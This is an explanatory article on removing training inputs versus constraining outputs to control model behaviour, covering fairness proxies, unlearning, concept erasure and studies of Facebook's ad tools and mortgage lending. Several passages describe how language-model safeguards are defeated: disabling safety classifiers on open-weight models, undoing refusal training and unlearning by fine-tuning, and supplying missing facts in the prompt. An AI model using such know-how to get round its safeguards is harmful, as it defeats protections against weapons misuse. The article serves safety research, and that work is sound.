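# Deleting Inputs or Constraining Outputs to Control Unwanted Model Behavior

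## Two ways to stop a model doing something

Machine-learning models learn their behavior from data, so a developer who wants a model to stop doing something usually cannot just delete a line of code. There are two broad alternatives, which developers often combine. Input deletion removes information before or during training, so that the model never learns it. An output constraint leaves the information in the model and restricts the text or decisions it produces. The two are easy to confuse, partly because several methods whose names suggest deletion only restrict outputs.

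### Three cases

A bank might train a model on past loans to predict which applicants will repay, then find that the model turns down creditworthy applicants from one racial group more often than those from another. Race is a protected attribute, a characteristic that the law forbids lenders to use in certain decisions. Deletion here means removing the race column from the data, and perhaps other columns that reveal race, such as postcode.

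With a constraint, the bank keeps its data and its model but sets a rule for the decisions. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed that people who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one whatever their group. The bank can meet this rule by giving each group its own cut-off on the model's score. But then it has to know each applicant's race, which deletion would have removed, so the two strategies can be incompatible for a lender.

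The second case is a language model, which learns to produce text from a very large body of writing. If that writing includes virology papers and laboratory protocols, the model might help someone make a weapon. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A developer could delete the relevant papers from the training text. It could instead constrain the finished model by training it to decline questions about making weapons, or by screening its inputs and outputs. Deciding what to delete is harder than it was for the bank, because race is one column in a table, whereas dangerous knowledge is spread across an unknown number of documents, many of which have ordinary uses.

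In the third case, a chatbot recites someone's personal data. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, imagine a training text that gives the phone number of a woman named Susan. The developer can delete the number by removing the sentence and retraining the model, or constrain the output by adding a filter that blocks any reply containing the number. European data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, to have companies erase their personal data. Researchers often read that right as covering trained models too, though this is open to dispute.

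### How a model is built, and where each method acts

The bank's model is the simpler kind. Its training data form a table with one row per past borrower and one column, or feature, for each thing the bank recorded, such as income or missed payments. A final column shows whether the borrower repaid. Training finds a formula that predicts the final column from the others. The formula gives each new applicant a score, and the bank lends to people who score above a threshold. The developer can therefore intervene before training by changing the columns, or afterwards by changing the threshold.

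A language model goes through more stages, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes in order. Developers first collect text from across the internet, remove duplicates and filter out some unwanted material. The model then processes this text in pretraining, while an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections between its many small processing units. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The weights then contain whatever the model has learned, but not in a readable form, so nobody can open the file and find the entry for Susan.

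Developers then fine-tune the model on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples, often with people rating its answers. Next, they build the model into a product with a chat interface, web access and content filters. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system built around several models. Finally, the company releases the model. It can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send requests, or it can publish them. Publishing the weights makes the model open-weight, meaning anyone can download, run and retrain it.

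Each of the methods has its place in this sequence.

| Stage | Method | What the developer does | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing features | Feature omission | Drops a column such as race | Input deletion |
| Collecting text | Data filtering | Removes selected documents or words before pretraining | Input deletion |
| After training | Exact unlearning | Retrains without certain data | Input deletion |
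| After training | Other unlearning | Alters the model so that it behaves as if it had not seen certain data | Usually output constraint |
| Fine-tuning | Refusal training | Teaches the model to decline certain requests | Output constraint |
| Building the product | Safety classifier | Screens requests and replies, or the model's internal activity, with a separate detector | Output constraint |
| Using the score | Rule on decisions | Changes who gets the loan at a given score | Output constraint |

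Much of the difference in cost comes from timing. The filtering in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used less than 1% of the training computation, but filtering has to happen before training, the most expensive stage. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer may learn that the filter missed something only at the end of a long training run, and may then have to start again. By contrast, a developer who finds a hole in a safety classifier can replace the classifier without changing the model.

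### Removal and suppression

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) sorts safeguards for open-weight models by whether they restrict access to a capability, remove it after pretraining, or prevent it from developing. It classes unlearning as an attempt at removal. Bogen and colleagues draw a distinction that is useful for judging whether unlearning removes anything.

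Research on unlearning developed around the European right to erasure. Researchers first wanted to know whether a company could remove one person's records from a trained model without paying to train a new one. The models they studied mostly sorted things into fixed categories, such as cat or dog. Generative models can produce almost any text or image, and researchers also began to use "unlearning" to mean stopping a model from producing certain content. Bogen and colleagues call the original aim targeted removal and the newer one targeted suppression. They argue that the two aims need different methods and may count differently in law.

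Removal, on their account, acts on the training data. The developer takes out the unwanted examples and trains a new model, or uses a procedure, set up in advance, that limits how much retraining each deletion requires. Either way, the deleted examples cannot have shaped the new weights. In suppression, the developer takes a model already trained on the data and either trains it further to steer it away from the unwanted content or puts a filter around it. This makes the content less likely to appear but doesn't guarantee that it never will.

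Most unlearning of generative models is suppression by this test, for several reasons:

- Retraining a large model for each deletion costs too much.
- The cheaper procedures for exact removal have to be in place before the original training starts, so they are no help with a model that already exists.
- People often want to erase something that is not a document. "How to synthesize a toxic molecule" has no single location in the training text, and a student could derive some toxic formulas from a high-school chemistry course. Deleting all of high-school chemistry would be far too broad.

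Researchers usually judge unlearning by prompting the model and reading its answers, but this may not distinguish a model that has lost a fact from one that still stores it but doesn't output it. Further training is more revealing. Bogen and colleagues cite work in which researchers unlearned hazardous biology from a model, then trained it on harmless, unrelated text, and the hazardous knowledge came back. The unrelated text is unlikely to have taught the model biology, so the knowledge had probably remained in the weights.

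*SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, divides methods into those meant to remove knowledge and those meant to suppress it. The first group includes running the training procedure in reverse on the unwanted text, and the second includes teaching the model to answer "I don't know". But the survey also reviews findings that many methods meant to remove knowledge may in practice work like suppression. A sensible default is to count exact unlearning as deletion and treat any other kind as an output constraint until someone has tried hard to bring the knowledge back and failed.

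Removal is not the better choice for every purpose. Suppression may not satisfy a law that requires a company to take data out of a model, but removal may not be enough when the concern is what the model produces. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator whose training images all carry Creative Commons licenses. The collection contains no unlicensed, copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but it does include people's own photographs of the character, and the model can still draw a recognizable Mickey.

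Suppression requires a filter that can recognize what it blocks. Even if a developer removed all information about Spiderman from an image model, the filter would still need information about Spiderman to block images of him. The same goes for Susan's phone number and the race of the bank's applicants.

### Three levels of access

How well a safeguard works depends on what the person trying to defeat it can reach. It helps to separate three levels.

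- Prompts only. The adversary types requests and reads replies. The developer runs the model and can watch the traffic.
- Prompts and search tools. The model can also look things up, or the adversary can paste a document into the prompt. Developers call what arrives this way in-context information, as opposed to what the model learned in training.
- The weights. The adversary has a copy of the model and can change it, retrain it, or connect it to any tool.

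A safety classifier can work well against someone who can only send prompts. According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), most frontier labs use basic data filtering, and those that keep their weights private can also add classifiers. Once the weights are public, a classifier gives very little protection. Casper and colleagues describe disabling it as trivial, since it is a separate program and the user can run the model without it. The developer also can no longer patch or withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous, because nobody can recall the copies.

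Refusal training and most unlearning survive that move because they change the weights themselves, but they do not survive much retraining. Casper and colleagues report that outside testers have needed at most several hundred steps of fine-tuning to undo even methods built to resist it. A step is one small adjustment of the weights on a batch of examples. The amount of further training needed to undo a safeguard is usually called its tamper resistance.

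Data filtering has almost the reverse profile. O'Brien and colleagues tested filtered language models at all three levels, alongside models protected by circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. Filtering held up far longer against fine-tuning, but the filtered models answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking blocked those answers but failed under fine-tuning. A filtered model lacks certain facts but reads as well as any other model, so it can use those facts when someone supplies them. Circuit breaking interferes with the model's processing, which further training can repair. No model in the study withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together.

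It is less clear how much the search-tool weakness matters. O'Brien and colleagues observe that if dangerous information is easy to search for, a person could find it without the model, so the model adds little. Casper and colleagues suggest that a model ignorant of a field may also search it badly, just as human outsiders search a field less well than experts do. They knew of no direct test of this in large models.

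### Why deletion has two reputations

The bank's problem comes from the columns it kept, so it does not depend on any of these levels. It can occur without an outsider tampering with the model or feeding it documents.

For that reason, researchers on fairness have long had a low opinion of deletion. Hardt and colleagues call it "naïve" to tell an algorithm to ignore protected attributes, because it can predict them from other features, which they term redundant encodings. Such features are proxies for the deleted attribute. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) had already listed redundant encoding as a successful attack on "fairness through blindness", with redlining as a well-known example. In redlining, a lender refuses services to whole neighborhoods because of who lives there. The lender can do this using addresses alone, without a record of anyone's race. A proxy can have a discriminatory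 effect even if the lender is unaware of it.

Research on dangerous knowledge has produced nearly the opposite ranking. Maiwald and colleagues write that strict filtering of the pretraining data has proved the most tamper-resistant of the safeguards developers have tried on open-weight models, and that it takes orders of magnitude more computation to undo than anything done after pretraining. But they also estimate that an attacker with suitable training text could reverse the filtering of a mid-sized language model for under $100 of computing.

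The latest gains build on deletion instead of replacing it. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered medical documents out of the training text, using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. At intervals during pretraining, it also trained the model to get worse at predicting some of the removed documents. The largest model trained this way, with about a billion weights, then needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as a model trained with filtering alone did.

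One field regards taking information out before training as a beginner's mistake, while another regards it as the hardest safeguard to undo. Both have good reasons, probably because the data left after deletion differs in how much it reveals about what was removed. A loan file without the race column still contains an address, which may predict race quite well. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that scientific knowledge is different because it is precise and comes from a small subset of the training documents, so little of the remaining data can substitute for it. Recovering deleted information from proxies or scattered hints is called reconstruction, and the more easily a model can do it, the less reliable deletion is.

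## Can the deleted information be predicted from what is kept?

Anyone planning to delete an input should first find out how well the remaining data predict it. Training adjusts a model to predict an outcome as accurately as possible. If the deleted input helps predict that outcome, and the remaining data contain information about the input, a model trained on the remaining data will tend to use that information because it improves the predictions.

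If the bank deletes race but keeps postcode, the deletion may still change its scores somewhat. Some invented numbers show how much.

### How much of a gap survives

Suppose two groups are the same size, and the bank used to approve 60% of applicants from group 1 and 40% from group 2. Each group has its own postcode, where 90% of its members live, and the rest live in the other group's postcode. Within each group, postcode made no difference to approval.

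A model that knows everyone's group predicts 60% for group 1 and 40% for group 2, a gap of 20 points. Without the group column, it can only learn the approval rate in each postcode:

- In postcode 1, the rate is 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 40% = 58%.
- In postcode 2, it is 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 40% = 42%.

Nine-tenths of group 1 now score 58% and the other tenth score 42%, for an average of 56.4%. Group 2 averages 43.6%. The gap between the groups is therefore 12.8 points, or 64% of the original 20. The deletion also creates a gap within each group. For example, members of group 1 who live in postcode 2 now score 16 points below the rest of their group.

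More generally, let A be 1 for group 1 and 0 for group 2, and suppose that X doesn't help predict Y once A is known. The expected outcome is then a + bA, where b is the original gap. Without access to A, a model's best prediction is a + bE[A|X], where E[A|X] is the probability that someone with data X belongs to group 1. The gap that remains in the predictions is b times the difference between the average of E[A|X] in group 1 and its average in group 2.

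To simplify this, write r for E[A|X] and p for the fraction of people in group 1. The average of r is E[r²]/p in group 1 and (p − E[r²])/(1 − p) in group 2. Subtracting gives (E[r²] − p²)/(p(1 − p)), which is the variance of r divided by the variance of A:

Surviving share = Var(E[A|X]) / Var(A)

In the postcode example, r is either 0.9 or 0.1, so its variance is 0.16. The variance of A is 0.25, so the ratio is 64%, as before. For two equal groups and a single proxy that is right a fraction q of the time in each group, the ratio is (2q − 1)².

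| What the model can still see | Share of the gap that survives |
|---|---|
| One proxy, right 70% of the time | 16% |
| One proxy, right 90% of the time | 64% |
| One proxy, right 99% of the time | 96% |
| Two independent proxies, each right 90% of the time | 78% |
| Ten independent proxies, each right 70% of the time | 73% |

A single weak proxy does less harm than its accuracy might suggest, but the harm grows as proxies are added. If two proxies are each 90% accurate, and within each group one gives no information about the other, they agree for 82% of people and are then right almost 99% of the time. When they disagree, they cancel out and r is 0.5. The variance of r is therefore about 0.82 × 0.488², or 0.195, which is 78% of 0.25. Real columns often overlap, as postcode and school do, so each new one usually adds less than this, but a lender may have hundreds of them. Datta, Fredrikson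 and colleagues remark in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) that with enough input features, one can expect any protected class to be predictable.

### When deletion widens a gap

The rule assumed that postcode matters only because it reveals group. Retained data usually predict the outcome for other reasons too, as income does for repayment. If the effects of the retained data X and group A simply add, the expected outcome is f(X) + bA, and the score without A becomes f(X) + b·E[A|X]. Deleting A then shrinks the part of the gap between groups that comes from A but doesn't change the part that comes from f(X). If A had been offsetting f(X), deleting it makes the total gap larger.

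Suppose two groups of equal size apply to a college. In each group, ability follows a bell curve with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. One group gets coaching that adds 10 points to its members' test scores without changing their ability. If the college knows who belongs to which group, it can subtract 10 points from the coached group's scores, so that the two groups have the same average predicted ability.

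A college that sees only test scores can't make this correction, because a score of 75 might come from an uncoached applicant with an ability of 75 or a coached one with an ability of 65. The best straight-line prediction adds 0.8 points of ability for each extra test point, whether or not the applicant was coached. Its predictions therefore average 8 points higher for the coached group, although the two groups are equally able. If the college admits the top 16% of applicants, it admits about 27% of the coached group and 5% of the uncoached group. With the correction, it would admit 16% of each.

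The arithmetic is the same as for the bank. The test contributes a gap of +10 points and the group correction contributes −10. After the group column is deleted, a straight-line model keeps only 20% of the correction, because group can be only partly predicted from test scores. The remaining gap is 10 − 2 = 8 points. A strong proxy for group would have helped by preserving the correction. The college could also do without the group column if it recorded who had been coached.

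### Running the check

To run the check, a developer trains a second model to predict A from X and tests it on people left out of its training data. This requires knowing A for at least a sample of people, so a developer who never collected the attribute can't run the check directly.

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, ran this test on several datasets common in fairness research. They reported the second model's AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen member of one group a higher score than a randomly chosen member of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

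| Dataset | Deleted attribute | AUC of the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (NIH) | Sex | 0.998 |
| Adult (income) | Marital status | 0.99 |
| Crime (violent crime rates) | Race | 0.98 |
| Adult (income) | Sex | 0.93 |
| German (credit risk) | Age | 0.79 |
| Compas (reoffending) | Race | 0.69 |
| Folktables (employment) | Race | 0.68 |

How well the deleted information can be predicted varies widely between datasets, and X-rays have no sex column to delete. Ceccon and colleagues also tested whether these differences matter for decisions. They changed some of the disadvantaged group's good outcomes to bad in the training data and trained models without the protected attribute. They then measured the gap between the groups in how often the model recognized people who really did have good outcomes. In Adult, changing a fifth of women's good outcomes raised the gap from 8 to 21 percentage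 points, and changing all of them raised it to 55. In Compas and Folktables, even changing all of them made no statistically significant difference. This would be expected if weak proxies don't let a model separate the groups, so that the altered records increase its errors in both. When the researchers removed the strongest predictors of sex from Adult one by one, the altered records widened the gap less.

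The second model can also be used to estimate the surviving share. The estimate is the average probability of belonging to group 1 that the model predicts for members of group 1, minus the average it predicts for members of the other group. In the postcode example this is 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64. The estimate depends on accurate probabilities, so the developer should check that about 80% of people given a probability of 80% are in group 1. Accuracy can miss an increase in the surviving share. Adding a second independent 90% proxy raises the share from 64% to 78%, but the accuracy of the best guess stays at 90% because both groups are equally likely when the proxies disagree. AUC rises from 0.90 to 0.97.

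A high score shows that A is recoverable, but a low score shows only that this particular model failed to recover it. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, describes features that reveal A only in combination. Suppose one column records a coin toss, and another records A if the coin came up heads and the opposite of A if it came up tails. Neither column alone predicts A, but together they determine it exactly. The second model therefore needs all the retained columns at once, and should be at least as flexible as the model the developer plans to use. It also needs data from the right population, because a feature might be uncorrelated with race across a whole country but strongly correlated with it in the city where the bank lends.

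An average score can also miss a small number of people whose group can be predicted almost with certainty. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, simulated a feature value that only 1% of people had. About 92% of those people belonged to a group that made up 20% of the population, yet the feature's AUC was 0.51. Such a feature would preserve almost none of the average gap, but a model could use it to treat those few people much as if it knew their group. Sharma, who works at the lender Upstart, therefore proposes testing the most revealing value or range of each feature instead of averaging.

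The threshold for that test has to depend on the size of the group. Suppose a lender flags any value whose holders are at least 95% from one group. If the group is half the population, a value must be 19 times as common among members as among others to be flagged. If the group is 3% of the population, it must be about 614 times as common, so the test would miss most proxies for small minorities. Sharma keeps the ratio constant instead. At a ratio of 19, the threshold is still 95% for the larger group but falls to 37% for the smaller one. Lenders often have to estimate race from names and addresses, which makes revealing values look less revealing than they are, so Sharma also suggests lowering the threshold further.

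Being able to recover A doesn't prove that the main model uses it. Tschantz also describes a test for this, which is to train the main model with and without A and compare how much weight it gives the suspected proxy. In the postcode example, postcode is worth 16 points without the group column and nothing with it, so it was standing in for group. The test is less clear when a training method spreads weight over every useful column. For example, some methods split the weight equally between two identical columns, so each looks like a proxy for the other.

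Datta and colleagues instead search inside the model for an intermediate step that both predicts the protected attribute and affects the output. This can catch deliberate concealment. In one of their examples, a bank accepts applicants from mostly white zip codes who are keen to borrow, and applicants from mostly Black zip codes who are not keen and would probably turn the loan down. Acceptance rates are equal, so the decisions alone don't reveal that the model is sorting people by race.

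### Erasing an attribute from text and images

If the check finds that A is recoverable, the developer could also delete the proxies. In a table, this means dropping more columns, which often loses information that has a legitimate use. Text and images have no columns to drop, but a neural network turns each document or picture into a long list of numbers, called a representation or embedding, and bases its output on that list. Researchers have tried to remove the attribute from these numbers, which is a form of input deletion for any model built on the embedding.

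In adversarial removal, two networks train against each other. An encoder turns the text into numbers that are useful for some task, while an adversary learns to predict the protected attribute from the same numbers. Training adjusts the encoder to do well at the task and to make the adversary do badly. Even if the adversary ends up predicting no better than chance, that does not prove the attribute is gone from the numbers.

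*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) tested that conclusion on Twitter messages. The researchers trained encoders to judge whether a message was positive or negative, or whether it mentioned another user, and balanced the data so that neither task was related to the author's race, sex or age. Even so, without an adversary, a new classifier could predict race from the sentiment encoder's output 64.5% of the time, where chance was 50%. Adversarial training reduced the adversary's accuracy to about 50%. But when the researchers froze the encoder and trained a new classifier with the same design on the same data, it predicted race correctly 56% of the time. Across four combinations of task and attribute, the new classifiers' accuracy was between 56% and 63%. On messages that the encoder had not trained on, accuracy for race and sentiment rose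 from 56% to almost 60%.

Adversarial training clearly removed some of the information, but it does not guarantee complete removal. Using larger adversaries, weighting them more heavily, or using several at once all helped, but none of these changes removed everything. This is likely because the encoder only has to keep the current adversary from predicting the information at each moment of training, whereas a new classifier can be trained on a representation that has stopped changing. Training a new classifier is therefore the more reliable test of whether the information is gone.

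Linear concept erasure does come with a guarantee, for a limited class of models. A linear classifier multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight and adds up the results. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that no linear classifier can predict a group better than a constant guess if, and only if, every group has the same average embedding. This is equivalent to every number in the embedding having zero covariance with group membership. Their method, also called LEACE, makes the averages equal while changing the embeddings as little as possible, measured by mean squared distance. It replaces each embedding x with

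x − W⁺PW(x − E[X])

Here W rescales the data to vary equally in every direction, P picks out the directions correlated with the group, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. With two groups, there is at most one such direction to remove.

Belrose and colleagues applied this to short biographies embedded by the language model BERT. Linear classifiers could then predict the subject's gender no better than chance, while the accuracy of a profession classifier fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. A measure of how differently the profession classifier recognized men and women in the same profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when the researchers refitted that classifier to the edited embeddings, the measure rose to 0.158, reversing most of the drop even though gender was still linearly unpredictable.

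In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that when an attribute is associated with the task, a linear eraser can hide it in the population as a whole or among people with the same true outcome, but not both, unless it also removes the linear information about the task. Suppose a model should diagnose collapsed lungs from chest X-rays, and the private fact to erase is whether the patient has a chest tube. Patients with tubes usually have collapsed lungs, so any useful linear score for the diagnosis will normally be higher, on average, for them than for patients without tubes. LEACE, a linear eraser, makes the two averages equal. The score can then stay useful only if patients with the same diagnosis get different average scores depending on whether they have a tube, which means the tube is not hidden among those patients.

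The guarantee is also exact only on the data used to fit the eraser, and it does not cover nonlinear models. He and colleagues erased attributes from four vision models' embeddings of celebrity photographs. On the fitting data, a linear classifier had an AUC of exactly 0.5, but the method forces that result, so it is not evidence of safety. On new photographs, the linear classifier reached about 0.55, while a small neural network reached between 0.86 and 0.90.

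A common audit also failed on the X-rays. An attacker could predict the tube with an AUC of 0.886 from the diagnosis alone and 0.804 from the erased embeddings alone, so the embeddings seemed to add nothing. But among patients with the same diagnosis, an attacker could still predict the tube from them with an AUC of 0.771. He and colleagues propose erasing the attribute separately within each diagnosis. This left about as much private information exposed to a capable attacker as LEACE did, but a linear model for diagnosing collapsed lungs lost only 0.04 of its AUC instead of 0.18.

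Belrose and colleagues conjecture that editing embeddings so that no nonlinear classifier can predict an attribute would also destroy useful information, unless the editor knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the embedding could hold the attribute in encrypted form, and no practical test would find it.

### What makes a feature a proxy?

So far, "proxy" has meant any retained information that predicts the deleted attribute. By that standard, almost everything is a proxy for something. Tschantz gives the example of a genetic test for the sickle cell allele. The result correlates with race, but it would be odd to say that someone using it to predict sickle cell anemia is using a proxy for race. The philosopher Gabrielle Johnson uses the term "hard proxy problem" for the question of which connections make one thing a proxy for another.

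The legal scholar Deborah Hellman, in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard* (2025), compares three kinds of answer using two imagined cases. In the first, the law bars a life insurer from using genetic information, but its model uses membership in a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease. In the second, a bank's model was never given anyone's race but uses zip codes and disproportionately excludes Black and Latino borrowers.

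- Statistical accounts look at why the feature is useful. For the legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz, a feature is a proxy if it predicts the outcome only because it correlates with the protected trait. This is the same condition that the surviving-share rule needs. The Facebook group meets it. Zip code doesn't, because it also reflects wealth and income, which predict repayment among people of the same race.
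- Historical accounts ask where the connection came from. For Johnson, a feature is a proxy if it picks out the people it does because of past acts of discrimination against the protected group, even if the two no longer correlate. Zip code plausibly qualifies, because segregation helped decide who lives where. The Facebook group probably doesn't, since people with a genetic disease might seek each other out in a society that had never mistreated them.
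- Intentional accounts ask why the decision-maker chose the feature. In a 1979 case about a hiring preference for veterans, nearly all of whom were men, the US Supreme Court held that the preference counted as sex discrimination only if legislators had adopted it because of its effect on women, not merely in spite of it. On this view neither imagined case involves a proxy, and machine learning would hardly ever produce one unless somebody asked for it.

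Hellman argues that all three accounts describe ways people really use the word, so no fact about proxies could settle which is correct. On her account, people want to know whether a decision based on the feature should face the same scrutiny as one based on the protected trait itself. That depends on why the trait is protected and on what discrimination is. If discriminating means acting for a certain reason, only the intentional account can be right, and a model with no reasons of its own will rarely discriminate by proxy. If it is enough for the trait to be one of the causes of the decision, all three accounts remain possible. Using a feature that is a proxy in Hellman's sense isn't necessarily wrong, but the bank needs a much better justification for doing so.

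One could object that this moves the difficulty to two questions that are at least as contested. Hellman accepts this and thinks it is why the problem is hard. Tschantz also doubts that a single definition is enough, and treats proxy discrimination as a cluster of related concerns that can each hold to varying degrees. He warns that eliminating it entirely would require either defining it artificially narrowly or forbidding almost all classification.

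## Leaving a protected attribute out of a decision model

Many developers know about proxies and still delete only the protected attribute. Researchers call this fairness through unawareness. The model then gives the same score to any two applicants whose remaining columns match, whatever their race or sex. This rules out direct use of the attribute, but groups whose other columns differ can still get different average scores.

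The method is intuitive because it seems that nobody can discriminate on the basis of something they don't know. A 2019 complaint about the Apple Card was that it gave a man a credit limit twenty times his wife's. Goldman Sachs, the bank behind the card, replied that its algorithms "do not know your gender". In *The Input Fallacy* (2022), the legal scholar Talia Gillis uses this reply as an example of a defense she thinks machine learning has made obsolete.

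The defense has a basis in US law, which recognizes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, while disparate impact means applying a neutral rule that has unequal effects without enough justification. Deleting the attribute mainly answers a charge of disparate treatment, a doctrine that applies whether or not the attribute is informative. If employers underpay women, a lender might predict repayment more accurately by taking sex into account, but Gillis notes that fair lending law would probably still forbid it.

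### The Facebook experiment

Companies rarely let outsiders compare a model before and after a deletion, but a lawsuit made this possible at Facebook. Advertisers could upload a list of people, such as their current customers, and Facebook's Lookalike Audiences tool would find other users who shared "common qualities" with them. In March 2018 the National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued Facebook for letting landlords and brokers exclude protected groups from seeing housing ads. In a settlement a year later, Facebook agreed to change Lookalike Audiences for housing, job and credit ads.

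The new version, Special Ad Audiences, could still use country, region, profession and field of study, but not age, gender, relationship status, religious views, political views, school, zip code, or whom users listed as being "interested in" on their profiles. Facebook said the tool relied on similarities in online behavior.

Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) compared both tools in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* by giving them the same lists. They built the lists from public voter records in New York and North Carolina, which give each voter's age and gender and, in North Carolina, race. Each tool created an audience of 1% of US users from each list. The researchers then showed both audiences the same plain ad for Google's search page. They could do this because Facebook did not check whether ads declared as housing, job or credit ads really were.

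Facebook reported the gender and age of the people who saw each ad. When the list contained only women, 96.1% of the people reached through the old tool were women, compared with 91.2% through the new one. When the list contained only men, over 99% of the people reached through the old tool were men, compared with over 95% through the new one. Switching from the all-male list to the all-female one therefore raised the share of women by about 95 points with the old tool and at least 86 with the new one, so roughly nine-tenths or more of the skew remained after the deletion.

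The age skew of the source lists carried over to the audiences about as well. With either tool, a list of voters aged 18 to 24 produced audiences with an average age of about 22. Lists of voters aged 65 and over produced audiences with average ages between 57 and 63. In the older groups, the new tool's audiences were slightly closer in age to the typical Facebook user, but the results were otherwise similar.

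These lists are a severe test because ten thousand randomly chosen women have little in common apart from being women, so a tool that looks for what they share is in effect looking for women. An employer's list would be more mixed, so the researchers also tried a realistic case, with Facebook as the employer. They uploaded every possible address of two to five letters ending in @fb.com, about 12 million in all, and Facebook matched 11,000 to real accounts. For comparison, they uploaded random American phone numbers until they had a list of the same size.

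A job ad sent to the audience that the new tool built from the employee list reached 88% men, compared with 54% for the audience built from the random list. Men aged 25 to 34 made up 48% of the people reached in the first audience and 15% in the second. An employer who used the tool to find more people like its staff, believing that deleting protected attributes prevented discrimination, would have advertised mostly to young men.

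#### Race and politics

Facebook did not report the race or politics of the people who saw an ad, so the researchers measured these indirectly. For example, they gave each tool a list of 10,000 white voters from North Carolina and kept a separate list of 900,000 white voters for measurement. Facebook's ad interface estimates how many people an ad could reach. In one case the estimate for the tool's audience was 397,000 people in the state, and it fell to 360,000 when the researchers excluded everyone on the large list, so the audience contained about 37,000 people from that list. Facebook could reach 81,000 people on the list, so about 46% of them were in the audience. The researchers then did the same with a large list of Black voters and compared the percentages.

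| Voters on the list of 10,000 | Tool | Share of same group's large list in the audience | Share of other group's large list in the audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Old | 61.0% | 16.0% |
| Black | New | 62.3% | 12.3% |
| White | Old | 42.0% | 16.9% |
| White | New | 35.8% | 10.4% |
| Democrats | Old | 51.6% | 31.8% |
| Democrats | New | 42.2% | 25.8% |
| Republicans | Old | 50.0% | 28.1% |
| Republicans | New | 47.0% | 25.0% |

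In these runs, deletion didn't reduce the racial skew. With the list of Black voters, Black people on the large lists were about four times as likely as white people to be in the old tool's audience, and about five times as likely to be in the new tool's. But when the researchers repeated this with 20 fresh lists for each race, the new tool's skew was slightly smaller than the old one's. The political skew was weaker with both tools.

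The result for race is less certain than those for gender and age. Most people in each audience did not appear in the North Carolina records, so their race was unknown. Sapiezynski and colleagues call the evidence "only suggestive" about the audiences as a whole.

The researchers did not accuse Facebook of breaking the settlement. The company had deleted the information it promised to delete, but users' online behavior still revealed much of it. The settlement's change to the tool also did not affect a later step, in which another algorithm decides which members of an advertiser's audience see each ad. The researchers sent two job ads to the same audience, which they expected to be roughly balanced by age and gender. Women made up 72% of the people who saw the ad for supermarket jobs, while men made up 66% of those who saw the ad for jobs in artificial intelligence. Facebook's later system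 adjusts who sees the ads at this step.

### A simulated mortgage lender

Facebook's tool searches for similar people, whereas a lender predicts a specific outcome. Gillis studied lenders' predictions using a simulation based on mortgage applications collected by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston. The data include more than 40 characteristics of each application and whether the lender denied it, but not whether borrowers later defaulted. Gillis therefore fitted a model of the denials and scaled it to published default rates.

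Gillis's imaginary lender trained a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees, on 2,000 applicants and used it to predict the risk of default for 2,000 others. The model did not use race as an input, but it still gave minority applicants a higher median risk than white applicants. Gillis then removed the ten variables most correlated with race. This narrowed the gap between the medians but did not close it, and part of the narrowing occurred because having fewer variables pushed everyone's predictions closer together.

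An earlier version of the simulation also included a model trained with race. Removing race left much of the difference between groups, and removing the ten correlated variables reduced it further. That version assumed that race had no direct effect on default, so reconstructing race would have done little to improve the model's predictions. The remaining differences must have come mainly from other characteristics that vary between groups. The result is good evidence that deletion fails to equalize predictions but weak evidence of reconstruction. The simulated defaults also reflect any bias in the original lenders' denials.

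Gillis tested reconstruction more directly by predicting protected attributes from the rest of the file. The AUC was 0.84 for whether an applicant was older than the local median and 0.9 for marital status. The predictors were mostly traditional lending variables, so a lender that also had shopping or phone records could probably predict the attributes more accurately.

The effect of leaving out a protected attribute depends on why the attribute was useful. Race may help predict default only because it stands in for something the lender can't see, such as wealth, in which case better data on wealth would make race redundant. But age may affect repayment directly, for instance if a borrower is likely to die before the loan ends. More data would then help the model reconstruct age without removing the reason to use it. With enough data, a model trained without age could make the same predictions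 as one trained with it.

Deleting proxies is also hard because people may pick the wrong ones. Zip code is the standard example of a proxy for race, but Gillis reports that the ordinary loan variables predicted whether an applicant was Black more accurately than zip code did. (The AUCs were 0.86 for the loan variables and 0.79 for zip code. The article's text reverses them, apparently by mistake, since its graph and conclusion show the loan variables predicting better.) A regulator who banned only zip codes would have left the better predictor in place.

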